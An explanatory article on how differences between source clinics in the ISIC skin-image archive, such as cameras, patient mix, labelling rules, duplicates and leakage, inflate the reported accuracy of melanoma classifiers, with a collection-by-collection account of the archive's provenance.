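# Melanoma classifiers trained on the ISIC archive: how differences between source clinics affect their reported accuracy

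## Melanoma classifiers, the ISIC archive and the problem of the source clinic

A melanoma classifier is a program that takes a photograph of a mark on the skin and returns a score for how likely the mark is to be melanoma, the deadliest of the common skin cancers. Most openly available classifiers were trained on the public image archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). The images come from hospitals and practices in several countries, which differ in their patients, cameras and methods of diagnosis. If one clinic sent mostly images of melanomas and another mostly images of harmless moles, a program can score well just by recognising which clinic an image came from. It will look accurate on any test that uses images from the same clinics, but that accuracy is a poor guide to how well it would work elsewhere.

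### Melanoma, moles and dermoscopy

Melanoma starts in the melanocytes, the cells that make the skin's pigment. The melanocytic nevus, or ordinary mole, starts in the same cells but is benign. Doctors call either one a lesion. *IMA++* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2025) cites World Health Organization figures of 330,000 new melanomas and 60,000 deaths from the disease in 2022.

Early detection makes a large difference to survival. ISIC puts five-year survival at about 98% when a surgeon removes the tumour while it is still in the outer layer of the skin. Kurtansky, the archive's administrator, gives 75% once the cancer has reached nearby lymph nodes and 35% once it has reached distant ones in *From Principles to Practice*. But an early melanoma can look much like a mole, even to a clinician, so doctors cut out many moles to be safe. The extreme case is American children, whose moles change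 often and who rarely get melanoma. According to ISIC, doctors perform over 500,000 biopsies on them a year to find roughly 400 melanomas.

Dermoscopy is the examination of skin with a dermatoscope, a magnifier, usually tenfold, with its own light. Polarised light or a film of liquid removes glare from the skin's surface and makes the pigment structures below it visible, such as networks, streaks and globules. Experts catch a larger share of melanomas with a dermatoscope than without one, and leave a larger share of harmless lesions alone. A camera attached to the dermatoscope photographs a single lesion, large in the frame, under fairly uniform light.

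Dermoscopic pictures are only fairly uniform, though. In *The SLICE-3D dataset*, Kurtansky, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) warn that dermoscopic datasets from several sources typically vary by source in colour, lighting and vignetting (darkening towards the edges). They also point out that dermatologists mostly take dermoscopic pictures of atypical lesions, those on their way to biopsy or short-term monitoring, so plain moles are scarce in the data. A single picture also leaves out the patient's other moles, which are useful for comparison because moles on one person tend to resemble each other, and one that looks different, the "ugly duckling", is more likely to be melanoma.

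### The ISIC archive

ISIC is a partnership of universities, hospitals and companies that began in 2013. The International Society for Digital Imaging of the Skin sponsors it, and its grants come from the US National Institutes of Health, the US Department of Defense and the Melanoma Research Alliance. Its administrator, Kurtansky, works at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Clinics contribute images under Creative Commons licences, and ISIC screens them for privacy and quality.

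The total number of images in the archive overstates how much a melanoma classifier can learn from it. Kurtansky counts 549,575 public images, and 1,203,229 with those still under embargo; *Deep Learning for Biopsy-Free Subtyping of Basal Cell Carcinoma from Dermatoscopic Images* (2026) gives 503,955 public ones. About 400,000 of the public images are small crops from whole-body photographs, with roughly the detail of a smartphone picture. Abhishek and colleagues put the public dermoscopic images at more than 120,000, and fewer still have a usable diagnosis. After dropping unlabelled images and some very rare classes, the 2026 study on basal cell carcinoma (another skin cancer) had 53,826 left, including 7,349 melanomas and 32,697 nevi. Different filters produce different datasets, so "trained on ISIC" does not specify which images a classifier was trained on. *Effect of Demographic Bias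 on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), for example, selected dermoscopic images that had the patient's age and sex on record and a benign or malignant label, which left 71,035 images, 8,596 of them malignant.

The archive became the standard source largely through its challenges, public competitions that ISIC has run since 2016. Each one gave computer scientists free labelled images, a fixed task and a ranking. ISIC lists 900 training images for 2016, 2,000 for 2017, 10,015 for the 2018 diagnosis task, 25,331 for 2019 and 33,126 for 2020, when over 3,300 teams took part. The 2024 challenge switched to the whole-body crops and had 401,059 of them. Abhishek and colleagues cite a survey of 177 papers on tracing the outlines of skin lesions, of which 168 used at least one ISIC dataset. Recent work still uses the archive. *M-IDoL* (2026), a general-purpose model for several kinds of medical image,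 relies on the ISIC challenge sets for its dermatology part. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) merges 29 public datasets into 1.1 million images, and the ISIC archive is the largest single source.

According to ISIC, by 2018 the leading algorithms were consistently beating clinicians in reader studies, in which doctors and programs judge the same pictures. Kurtansky and colleagues, who belong to ISIC, caution that such results hold for single images of preselected lesions from a limited set of diagnoses. The results provide little evidence of how a program would perform in an ordinary consultation, and none of how it would perform on pictures from a clinic that was not in its training data.

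### Training, validation and test

An image classifier is now usually a neural network, a long chain of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. In training, a program feeds the network an image, compares its score with the reference diagnosis (the one treated as correct), and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole training set. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over all the images, regardless of where they came from.

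Researchers divide their labelled images into three parts. They use the training set to set the network's weights. During training, they use the validation set to check whether the network is still improving on images outside the training set or has begun to memorise, and to choose between versions. They keep the test set aside until the end and report the network's accuracy on it. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) write in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that teams often reuse the same development data over many rounds of work, so information leaks from the test set into the design and the reported accuracy drifts upwards.

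A more basic problem is how researchers split the images into training and test sets. They usually do it at random. If five clinics each supplied 2,000 images and researchers keep 20% for testing, the test set holds about 400 images from each clinic, and the training set holds the other 1,600, taken with the same camera and from the same kind of patient. This in-distribution test measures how well the classifier does on more images from the clinics it was trained on. Splitting by image can also put photographs of the same patient, or even the same lesion, in both sets. Splitting by patient fixes this, but the same clinics still supply both sets. Only a hospital split tests the classifier on clinics that were kept out of training.

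An out-of-distribution test uses images from sources other than those used in training. Sonune, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, reviewed 125 studies from 2015 to 2025 and found that high scores usually came from curated datasets, internal splits or splits by image. They count a study as stronger evidence only if, among other things, it split its data by patient and also tested on an independent dataset. This rule is sensible because scores from internal and independent tests are hard to compare. In *Predicting the clinical management of skin lesions using deep learning*, for example, a network trained on 413 images from a teaching atlas and tested on ISIC images did worse on melanoma than an earlier network trained on over 12,000 ISIC images and tested on others from the archive. The gap comes from both the amount of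 data and the change of source, and the two scores alone are not enough to separate these effects.

### Measures of accuracy

A hypothetical test set contains 1,000 lesions, 100 of them melanomas. A classifier flags 80 of the melanomas and 90 of the 900 benign lesions.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of lesions that are melanoma | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Sensitivity | Share of melanomas that raise an alarm | 80 of 100, or 80% |
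| Specificity | Share of benign lesions that raise none | 810 of 900, or 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average, over the diagnostic classes, of the share the classifier gets right in each | (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85% |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of sensitivity and the share of alarms that are correct | 80 of 170 alarms are correct (47%), so F1 = 0.59 |
| AUC | Chance that a random melanoma gets a higher score than a random benign lesion | Melanomas score 0.9 and 0.4, moles 0.6 and 0.1. The melanoma is ahead in 3 of the 4 pairs, so AUC = 0.75 |

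Plain accuracy, the share of all lesions classified correctly, is 89% here. A program that labelled every lesion benign would reach 90% without finding a single melanoma, and its balanced accuracy would be 50%. F1 also has a weakness, because it changes with prevalence. If the same classifier, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is applied to 1,000 lesions of which only 10 are melanomas, it correctly flags 8 melanomas and wrongly flags 99 benign lesions, and its F1 falls from 0.59 to 0.14. F1 scores from clinics with different melanoma rates are therefore not comparable.

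The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) has the advantage of not requiring a threshold for flagging melanoma. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC does not depend on prevalence within one clinic, but it can be very misleading when data from several clinics are pooled.

### Two clinics and two cameras

Suppose a cancer hospital sends 1,000 images to a shared dataset, 900 of melanomas and 100 of moles. A screening practice sends 1,000 images, 100 of melanomas and 900 of moles. The hospital's camera darkens the corners of every picture, while the practice's does not. Researchers shuffle the images, train a classifier on 80% of them and test it on the remaining 400, about 200 from each clinic.

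A network that had learned only to call an image a melanoma if its corners are dark would catch 180 of the 200 melanomas in the test and correctly classify 180 of the 200 moles as benign. Its sensitivity and specificity would both be 90%, and its balanced accuracy, F1 and AUC would all be 0.90. But its AUC within each clinic would be 0.5, because every image from the same clinic would get the same score.

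Suppose a new clinic adopts a program that has learned to treat dark image corners as a sign of melanoma. The clinic sees 1,000 lesions, 50 of them melanomas. If its camera darkens the corners, the program flags all 1,000 lesions, 950 of them wrongly. If its camera does not, the program flags none and misses all 50 melanomas. Its accuracy is still 95%, so someone who checked only accuracy might approve it.

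The dark corner is a shortcut, an image feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical connection to it. The shortcut works because of a site-level confound. The clinic affects how the picture looks and is also associated with the mix of diagnoses, so the picture can predict the diagnosis for reasons unrelated to the lesion. *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis* (Bissoto, 2024) draws this as a causal diagram for real dermoscopic data, in which the hospital's way of taking pictures leaves artefacts in the image and the hospital's part in the dataset is tied to the diagnoses. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) presents much the same diagram in its melanoma case study and traces the link between clinic and diagnosis to differences in referral and biopsy practice. The ISIC archive has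 enough of this confounding to support an experiment, and *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024) uses its images to build a benign-against-malignant task in which the hospital is the confounding factor.

A real network would learn something from the lesion as well as from the corners, and this makes the fault harder to see. Take a pattern that is three times as common in melanomas as in moles. At the cancer hospital the odds of melanoma start at 9 to 1, the pattern triples them to 27 to 1, and the probability is 96%. At the screening practice they start at 1 to 9 and rise to 3 to 9, which is 25%. If nothing in the picture gave the clinic away, the odds in the pool would go from 1 to 1 up to 3 to 1, or 75%. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write the general relation as

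*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *x*, *a*) · *p*(*a* | *x*), summed over the groups *a*,

where *x* is the image, *y* the diagnosis and *a* the group that the patient belongs to. They have groups such as sex and race in mind, but the algebra does not change if *a* is the source clinic. The last factor states how clearly the image reveals the group. When it reveals the group fully, the network is free to use a separate rule for each.

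In the pooled data, 96% and 25% are the correct probabilities of melanoma. A network that ignored the dark corners would do worse on the pooled test, so neither standard training nor an in-distribution test gives a reason to remove the shortcut. Jones and Glocker prove a version of this result, that removing group information from a network cannot help when the test data have the same distribution as the training data. The shortcut does harm only at the third clinic. The odds of melanoma there are 1 to 19, and the pattern raises them to 3 to 19, so the correct probability is 14%. If that clinic's camera produced dark corners, the network would give 96%.

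### What changes from clinic to clinic

A classifier can do worse in a new clinic without having used a shortcut. Clinics can differ in the appearance of their images, the prevalence of melanoma, and the rules for labelling images, and each difference needs a different fix.

Appearance covers the camera, the lighting, the resolution and the habits of whoever takes the picture. Castro and colleagues use the term acquisition shift for changes in these factors, which make the same skin look different in the image. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) describes a case in which a network trained in the standard way learns scanner artefacts specific to one location and then fails where they are absent. The usual remedies standardise the images or train the network to rely on features that all sources share. In dermoscopy, *Mitigating the Influence of Domain Shift in Skin Lesion Classification* (2023) compares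 eight such methods on 11 datasets. It also measures the technical and biological differences between the datasets, which most earlier work had assumed without measuring.

Label shift is a difference in prevalence between the training data and the place of use, and it is large within the archive. *Robust Learning via Conditional Prevalence Adjustment* (2023) sorts about 70,000 ISIC images into ten groups by place and period and reports that the melanoma rate differs greatly between them. If only the prevalence has changed and the new clinic's rate is known, arithmetic can correct the scores, as in the step from 75% to 14% above. Assuming that only the prevalence has changed is a strong assumption, because melanomas have to look the same in both places, and a referral hospital may well see later and more obvious tumours than a screening practice does.

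Correcting for the wrong kind of shift is wasted effort. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) notes that methods that handle acquisition shift fail under prevalence shift. Butler and colleagues describe the opposite error in a hypothetical example, where investigators reweight the data for a sepsis model that has failed at a second hospital. This does not help, because the two hospitals use different monitors and the readings needed recalibration.

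Labelling rules are the least visible of these differences. The archive includes both biopsy results and labels that an expert assigned by looking at the photograph, and it has a field for how each diagnosis was confirmed. Only the expert's labels depend on the photograph, and Castro and colleagues suggest checking for this by asking whether the label would have changed if someone had edited the picture beforehand. Biopsy labels have a selection bias, because doctors take a biopsy only from lesions that already look suspicious. Datasets also differ in their categories. *BenchMD* (2023) merges the labels of three public skin datasets into five common classes, but the diagnoses within each class are still more specific in some datasets than in others.

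Jones and Glocker tested how inconsistent labels affect accuracy. In each of eleven combinations of dataset and patient group, including skin images, they relabelled a random 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, trained a network on the result and tested it on correct labels. When the network could easily identify a patient's group from the image, accuracy fell mainly for the mislabelled group, because the network had learned that group's faulty rule separately. Accuracy did not fall significantly when the AUC for identifying the group was below 0.9. By the same logic, a classifier trained on images from a clinic with its own diagnostic habits and a recognisable camera would learn those habits. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for a change in labelling rules other than recalibrating the labels or annotating some of the images again, which is slow.

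## The clinics and collections behind the archive

The ISIC archive grew one collection of images at a time. The people who assembled each collection decided which patients, cameras and diagnoses to accept, and several clinics supplied more than one collection under different rules. The clinic's name is therefore only part of an image's provenance, the record of where, when, how and from which patients it was obtained. For some images, even the clinic is hard to identify.

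### The early archive: Sloan Kettering and SONIC

Five of the oldest collections on ISIC's list come from Memorial Sloan Kettering, are dated 2015 and 2016, and differ widely in the lesions they include. MSK-1 has 1,678 images of moles and melanomas, taken before the clinic had modern digital cameras. MSK-2 has 4,880 images of many kinds of biopsied lesions, including over 500 melanomas. MSK-3 has 466 images from a search that did not filter by diagnosis, and most show nevi or basal cell carcinomas. MSK-4 has 2,050 images, which the contributors found by searching for patients who had had melanoma or whose doctors had suspected it. MSK-5 contains only seborrheic keratoses, 111 harmless warty growths that three experts identified by agreement, without a biopsy.

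The other large early source was the Study of Nevi in Children (SONIC), which followed schoolchildren in Massachusetts to learn how moles develop. *Robust Learning via Conditional Prevalence Adjustment* includes a Massachusetts group of 9,251 ISIC images with no melanomas, which matches SONIC. The SONIC images show ordinary moles on children who had no particular reason to see a dermatologist, and many include a coloured patch stuck next to the mole.

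*The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) reports that the archive held 13,786 dermoscopic images in February 2018, of which 11,861 were nevi. If all the SONIC images were there by then, they made up two thirds of these images and more than three quarters of the nevi. In that case, a network trained on the archive would have learned to recognize benign moles mainly from images of children, while all its melanoma images came from other people.

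The five Sloan Kettering sets now hold 9,185 images. Adding SONIC brings the total to 18,436, more than the whole archive held in 2018, so the Sloan Kettering sets have probably grown since then under the same names. A paper that reports training on "MSK-2" without a date does not identify a fixed set of images.

### HAM10000: a Vienna department and a Queensland practice

HAM10000 ("Human Against Machine with 10000 training images") contains 10,015 images, which became the training set for the diagnosis task of the 2018 challenge. Most come from the dermatology department of the Medical University of Vienna, but 2,259, more than a fifth, come from Cliff Rosendahl's skin cancer practice in Queensland.

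The Vienna part has three series from three periods. Before the department had digital cameras, its dermatologists photographed lesions on slide film through a Heine Dermaphot, mostly for teaching and archiving. Tschandl and colleagues scanned these slides, cropped them around the lesion and adjusted contrast and colour by hand, which gave 439 images. From 2005 the department used a DermLite FOTO, a digital camera system for dermoscopy, and often took three pictures of a lesion at different magnifications. This series has 3,363 images. In 2015 the department added the MoleMax HD, which it uses to monitor the moles of high-risk patients over time. This system supplied 3,954 images, of which 3,720 show nevi and only 24 show melanomas.

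Other doctors refer patients to the Vienna clinic because of their high risk. These patients often have many moles and a personal or family history of melanoma, and they return every 6 to 12 months so that dermatologists can compare their atypical moles with earlier pictures. Rosendahl's patients come from primary care in a region with a lot of skin cancer. Their skin typically has severe sun damage, so brown sun spots and widened blood vessels often surround the lesion. Tschandl and colleagues kept these features in the images because a doctor would see them too, but the skin around a lesion can therefore give some clue to which country the image came from.

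Rosendahl took all his pictures between 2008 and May 2017 and kept them in PowerPoint files, one for each month. Tschandl and colleagues extracted 36,802 images that had a matching pathology report and kept about 6% of them. They dropped overview photographs, lesions without pigment and diagnoses outside their seven classes. In both countries they also removed blurred pictures, lesions of the eye, nails and mucous membranes, and lesions whose pathology report was ambiguous. They corrected images that were too dark or had a yellow or green tinge, which moved the colours towards blue and red. A clinic that runs a classifier on its own uncorrected photographs skips all of these steps.

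The reference diagnoses came from four sources: pathology, confocal microscopy (a way of imaging living skin at nearly the level of single cells), follow-up without change, and agreement between two of the dataset's creators. Pathology covers 53.3% of the images overall, but the share ranges from all of the Queensland images and scanned slides to 77.1% of the DermLite series and just 1.2% of the MoleMax series. The benign moles from Queensland are therefore likely to be of a different kind from those in the MoleMax series, which came from Vienna. The MoleMax moles were labelled benign because they stayed the same for a year and a half, while the Queensland moles had worried a doctor enough to be cut out and were labelled benign after a pathologist examined them under a microscope.

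The original HAM10000 set of 10,015 images has 6,705 nevi and 1,113 melanomas, so it is 11% melanoma. Any secondary description that gives it 6,705 melanomas has swapped the two counts, which would make the set 67% melanoma. The name HAM10000 is also now ambiguous. ISIC's collection of that name has 11,720 images, which equals the original 10,015 plus the 193 validation images and 1,512 test images of the 2018 diagnosis task.

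### BCN20000: hard cases from Barcelona

The Hospital Clínic in Barcelona is also a referral centre for high-risk patients and receives difficult cases from other hospitals in the region. In *BCN20000*, Hernández-Pérez, Combalia and colleagues (2024) describe 18,946 dermoscopic images of 5,583 lesions from 2010 to 2016. They deliberately kept much of what HAM10000 excluded: lesions on nails and mucous membranes, lesions too large for the opening of the dermatoscope, and lesions with little pigment.

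Doctors at the hospital first photographed a sticker with the patient's name and number, then the lesion from a distance, close up, and through the dermatoscope. The 94,302 resulting pictures were stored in folders sorted by camera and month, with the four types mixed together. Hernández-Pérez and colleagues trained one network to sort the pictures by type and another to find the stickers, which they read with text recognition software. They then assigned each name to the pictures that followed it and looked up the diagnosis in the doctors' spreadsheets. People checked the results, because a missed sticker could have assigned one patient's photographs to another. Several readers also judged whether each diagnosis was plausible for its image and discarded images on which they could not all agree.

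The team divided the collection for the ISIC challenges into 12,413 training images with public diagnoses and 6,533 test images without them. Only the test set includes an "unknown" category, for lesions such as scars and inflammation that fit none of the eight training classes.

About a fifth of the images have a dark frame around the lesion. Hernández-Pérez and colleagues expected these frames to bias networks and cropped them out automatically. Balanced accuracy then rose in all six networks they tested, but only by 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points, which is within the variation between their repeated runs. They used Barcelona images for both training and testing, so the experiment could not show how the frames affect a classifier used at another clinic.

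### The 2020 challenge set: five clinics, and a sixth for testing

For the 2020 challenge, ISIC wanted several lesions from each patient, so that a program could look for the one that differs from the rest. *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas* (Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting 33,126 images of moles, melanomas and benign lesions that resemble melanoma, from 2,056 patients. Of these, 584 show melanomas, all with a pathology report, and 1,424 show biopsied benign lesions. The remaining 31,118 (94%) show lesions that were not biopsied, which doctors considered benign by agreement or because they had not changed for at least six months.

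The training images came from five contributors in New York, Barcelona, Brisbane, Vienna and Sydney, each with its own way of finding them:

- Memorial Sloan Kettering searched for patients with several photographed lesions and a confirmed melanoma between 2015 and 2019. Staff there photograph through a dermoscopic attachment on a camera or a smartphone.
- Barcelona took lesions from its own MoleMax HD system, either benign ones with more than 18 months of follow-up or ones that a surgeon had removed. When there was a series of pictures, it used the middle one.
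- The University of Queensland contributed images from three research studies in Brisbane. One recruited members of the general public from the electoral roll, and two of them photographed every mole over 5 mm.
- Vienna used MoleMax images from 2015 to 2019, and left out lesions that had already appeared in the 2018 or 2019 challenge.
- Two specialist melanoma services in Sydney supplied lesions that a clinician or patient had chosen for monitoring, along with lesions photographed before surgery.

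The test set has 10,982 images from the same five contributors and a sixth, the Andreas Syngros Hospital in Athens. ISIC included Athens to measure how well algorithms classify out-of-distribution images, in this case from a clinic absent from the training data. However, the ranking of competitors was based mainly on images from clinics in the training data.

*Robust Learning* lists the sizes of its groups of ISIC images by place and period. Five of the groups add up to exactly 33,126 images, the size of the training set, so they are evidently the five contributors' shares: 11,108 images from New York, 8,449 from Queensland, 7,311 from Barcelona, 4,374 from Vienna and 1,884 from Sydney.

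Rotemberg and colleagues knew that cameras and lighting had changed over the years and that these changes might reveal the diagnosis. When a benign lesion had photographs from several visits, they picked one that would bring the dates for patients with and without melanoma closer together. They also removed some images so that both groups had similar numbers of lesions per patient. Neither step corrected for differences between clinics. Two dermoscopy experts looked for labels that seemed wrong by reviewing the images in groups of 30 that shared a diagnosis, which led to the removal of 2.7% of the images. They spent 4 seconds on a group with one error and 11 seconds on a group with several, so they would have caught obvious mistakes but few subtle ones.

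### SLICE-3D: crops from whole-body photographs

Kurtansky and colleagues obtained the 2024 challenge set, SLICE-3D, from a different kind of source, machines in which 92 fixed cameras photograph a person's entire skin at once. Software finds the lesions and cuts out a 15 by 15 mm square around each one larger than 2.5 mm, and around any lesion a doctor has marked. The 401,059 crops come from over 1,000 patients at seven clinics between 2015 and 2024. Six of the clinics had contributed to the 2020 challenge, and the University Hospital of Basel was new.

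This design reduces two problems of the older collections. All seven clinics used the same model of machine and nobody retouched the images, so camera differences reveal much less about which clinic an image came from. The software also crops images of ordinary moles that no doctor would have chosen to photograph. The patients still differ from those seen in ordinary practice, because the clinics gave priority to people who had already had a biopsy or skin cancer.

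A crop has a "strong" label if doctors biopsied the lesion within three months of the photograph. All the others have a "weak" label, which means that doctors did not biopsy the lesion and Kurtansky and colleagues assume it is benign. A melanoma that everyone overlooked would therefore be labelled benign. The crops are also not dermoscopic, so they are of limited use for training or testing a classifier meant for dermoscopic images.

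| Collection | Images | Source clinics | Patients | Basis of the benign labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSK-1 to MSK-5 | 9,185 | Memorial Sloan Kettering, New York | Patients of a cancer centre, under five selection rules | Mostly biopsy |
| SONIC | 9,251 | A school study in Massachusetts | Children | No biopsy |
| HAM10000 | 10,015 | Vienna and one practice in Queensland | High-risk referrals in Vienna, primary care patients in Queensland | Biopsy for all Queensland images; often follow-up or expert agreement in Vienna |
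| BCN20000 | 18,946 | Barcelona | Referrals, many of them difficult cases | Biopsy, confocal microscopy, follow-up or two dermatologists |
| 2020 training set | 33,126 | New York, Barcelona, Brisbane, Vienna, Sydney | Mostly high-risk, with at least three images each | Follow-up or expert agreement for 96% |
| SLICE-3D | 401,059 | The same five cities, Athens and Basel | People with whole-body photographs | Clinical judgement, unless there was a biopsy |

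### One clinic, several collections

Barcelona appears three times in this table. Its images in BCN20000 show lesions that doctors photographed one at a time with three ordinary cameras, often because the case was hard. Its images in the 2020 set are mainly of moles that the hospital was monitoring on its MoleMax, and the melanoma rate is far lower. The hospital also contributed 7,729 pictures of larger areas of skin to iToBoS, a 2025 collection for programs that locate lesions. Vienna supplied the three series in HAM10000 and part of both the 2020 set and SLICE-3D. It is also one of five contributors to MILK10k, which pairs a close-up with a dermoscopic image of each lesion. "Queensland" refers to Rosendahl's practice in HAM10000 but to volunteers in university studies in the 2020 set.

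Researchers have grouped the images by source in different ways. The main Vienna group in *Robust Learning* has 7,818 images, exactly as many as there are nevi and melanomas in all of HAM10000. It therefore seems to include the 1,145 nevi and melanomas from Queensland, about 15% of the group. If so, a method that adjusts for the melanoma rate "in Vienna" is using the average rate of two very different practices.

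*FLamby* (2022), a benchmark for training a network across hospitals without pooling their images, divides the 2019 challenge images into six simulated hospitals, but three of these are the same Vienna department, split by camera. *FIDAL* (2026) uses the four largest as a "multi-center" benchmark, although two of the four are that department. Separating the Vienna series can be useful, since a network may well fail when it moves from one to another. But the series differ in their patients, their cameras and how doctors confirmed the diagnoses, so a drop in accuracy between them could not be attributed to any one of these differences, and it would not be evidence of how the network would perform in a new hospital.

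Mou, Welten and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed Learning for Melanoma Classification using Personal Health Train*, also simulated training across institutions. They randomly divided the 2019 images into three equal shares, each with the same mix of diagnoses, and acknowledge that this is the ideal situation. The images came from real clinics, but the random division spread each clinic's images over all three shares, which removed the differences between institutions that make such training hard.

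The names of collections and challenges also get mixed up. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* lists "ISIC-2019" as 18,946 images, mainly from Barcelona. That is the size of BCN20000, while the 2019 challenge had 25,331 training and 8,238 test images. The same list describes the 2020 images as coming mostly from Australia, but Queensland and Sydney supplied less than a third of the training set. ISIC's own list of collections includes one titled "My" with 18,946 images, presumably a user's copy of BCN20000, and three overlapping versions of a set from a Buenos Aires hospital. Adding up the collections would count many images more than once.

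### The missing 2,903 images of the 2019 training set

Of the 25,331 images in the 2019 training set, 10,015 came from HAM10000, 12,413 from Barcelona, and 2,903 from a third source that researchers often leave out when they describe the set. ISIC's download page lists this source as "MSK Dataset: (c) Anonymous", with a reference to the papers on the 2017 and 2018 challenges. MSK stands for Memorial Sloan Kettering.

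Only some of these images can be traced individually. *FLamby* assigns 819 to Sloan Kettering. According to Owkin's documentation for the same data, *Fed-ISIC 2019*, the dataset includes only the 23,247 images whose centre could be extracted. The remaining 2,084 have no centre on record, and the only source for attributing them to Sloan Kettering is that one line of the download page.

Subtracting the class counts for HAM10000 and BCN20000 from those for the whole 2019 training set gives the number of missing images with each diagnosis. *Integrating features of radiomics and CNN models for early skin cancer detection* lists the counts for the whole set, and the papers on HAM10000 and BCN20000 list their own.

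| Diagnosis | Whole 2019 set | HAM10000 | Barcelona | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 4,522 | 1,113 | 2,857 | 552 |
| Nevus | 12,875 | 6,705 | 4,206 | 1,964 |
| Benign keratosis | 2,624 | 1,099 | 1,138 | 387 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 3,323 | 514 | 2,809 | 0 |
| Dermatofibroma (a benign nodule) | 239 | 115 | 124 | 0 |
| Vascular lesion | 253 | 142 | 111 | 0 |

The remainders add up to exactly 2,903, so the third source supplied only melanomas, nevi and benign keratoses. Every basal cell carcinoma in the set therefore comes from Vienna, Queensland or Barcelona. Leaving out the unrecorded images, as Owkin did, removes melanomas and benign lesions from one clinic and no other cancers.

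The two classes missing from this table show that labels can change when images move from one set to another. HAM10000 has a single class of 327 images for actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by the sun, and Bowen's disease, an early form of squamous cell carcinoma. The 2019 counts add up only if 130 of these images were relabeled as actinic keratosis and 197 as squamous cell carcinoma, so the same picture has different labels in 2018 and 2019.

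*Integrating features of radiomics and CNN models* also describes the 2019 images as coming from leading tertiary care centres, or specialised hospitals that take referrals. The 2,259 images from Rosendahl's practice are an exception. They are the only ones in the 2019 set from the kind of primary care practice where such a classifier might be most useful.

### Repeated images and leakage

Rotemberg and colleagues report that a clerical error put 425 exact duplicates into the 2020 training set. They kept the duplicates so that the data would match the competition's, and published a list of them. But ISIC's landing page for the dataset still describes 33,126 images of "unique" lesions, so a researcher who reads only that page would not know to remove the duplicates.

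If one copy of an image is in the training set and another is in the test set, a network can get the test image right by having memorised it. This leakage makes accuracy look higher than it is. It can also occur, less obviously, with different photographs of one lesion. HAM10000 includes many of these, taken from different angles, at different magnifications and with different cameras. Tschandl and colleagues present them as an advantage because they give a network natural variation to learn from, which is true as long as all the pictures of a lesion are in the same set.

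A random split by image will often put photographs of the same lesion in both the training and test sets. If 20% of images go to the test set and a lesion has two photographs, a test image has an 80% chance that its partner is in the training set. With three photographs, the chance that at least one of the others is there is 96%. BCN20000 has 3.4 images per lesion on average, so under such a split most of its test images would show a lesion that also appears, with its diagnosis, in the training set. Hernández-Pérez and colleagues describe their split as a stratified random sample of images, except that the "unknown" category went entirely to the test set. If they sampled literally by image, the official Barcelona test has this weakness too. Their summary table labels its counts as patients, but they add up to 12,413, the number of training images.

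DermaMNIST is a popular miniature version of HAM10000 with a fixed split. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) found duplicates and wrong labels in DermaMNIST, as well as leakage between its training and evaluation parts, and published a corrected version.

The challenge sets also overlap. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022), Abhishek compared the three sets for outlining lesions from 2016 to 2018 and found 1,940 images in at least two of them and 706 in all three. The 2016 training set has 900 images, so over three quarters of it reappears in both later years. A researcher who trained on the 2018 set and tested on the 2016 set, thinking it was independent, would mostly be testing on training images. Cassidy and colleagues did the same comparison for the diagnosis sets from 2016 to 2020 and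 produced a cleaned set of 56,987 images.

*An interpretable imbalanced semi-supervised deep learning framework for improving differential diagnosis* (2022) removed 11,542 duplicates from the 2018 to 2020 training sets and 78 images from the test sets. The great majority of the training duplicates must come from HAM10000, since all 10,015 HAM10000 images are in both the 2018 and 2019 sets. After the cleaning, the average accuracy of the study's network fell from 97.90% to 94.07%, so its error rate nearly tripled. Leakage is probably the main reason, but the cleaned training set was also smaller, and the two averages do not separate these effects.

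Merging the 2019 and 2020 sets to get more melanomas also risks including the same lesions or patients twice. Vienna excluded lesions that had been in earlier challenges, but Rotemberg and colleagues describe no such rule for Barcelona, whose search covered 1998 to 2020 and so includes all the years of BCN20000. The Vienna rule applies only to lesions, so a patient could have different moles in the two sets. The 2020 set has patient codes but the 2019 set has only lesion codes, so nobody outside the clinics can check whether the same patients appear in both.

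Kurtansky and colleagues checked SLICE-3D for duplicates more carefully. They compared the pixels of all pairs of images to rule out exact copies. They then used a network to find the most similar weakly labelled crop for each crop of a biopsied lesion, and looked at each pair. Fewer than 5% of these pairs showed the same lesion twice, and they removed the extra copy. MILK10k, from 2025, deals with overlap between collections by listing the old ISIC number of any lesion already in the archive.

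### Missing records of cameras and clinics

Rotemberg and colleagues state that the contributing clinics did not record the device when they took the pictures for the 2020 set. They report that Vienna and Barcelona used the MoleMax HD, so the camera system is known for those clinics' images as a whole. Staff in New York and Sydney used either a camera or a smartphone, and the data do not indicate which one took a given image. Image sizes range from about 0.3 to 24 million pixels, which suggests that the equipment varied widely.

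Digital photographs usually carry EXIF data, a hidden block of text that includes the camera model and the date. Tschandl and colleagues deleted it from HAM10000 to protect patients' privacy, and ISIC stripped it from the 2016 challenge images. This was reasonable, but it also removed the easiest way to check which camera took each picture.

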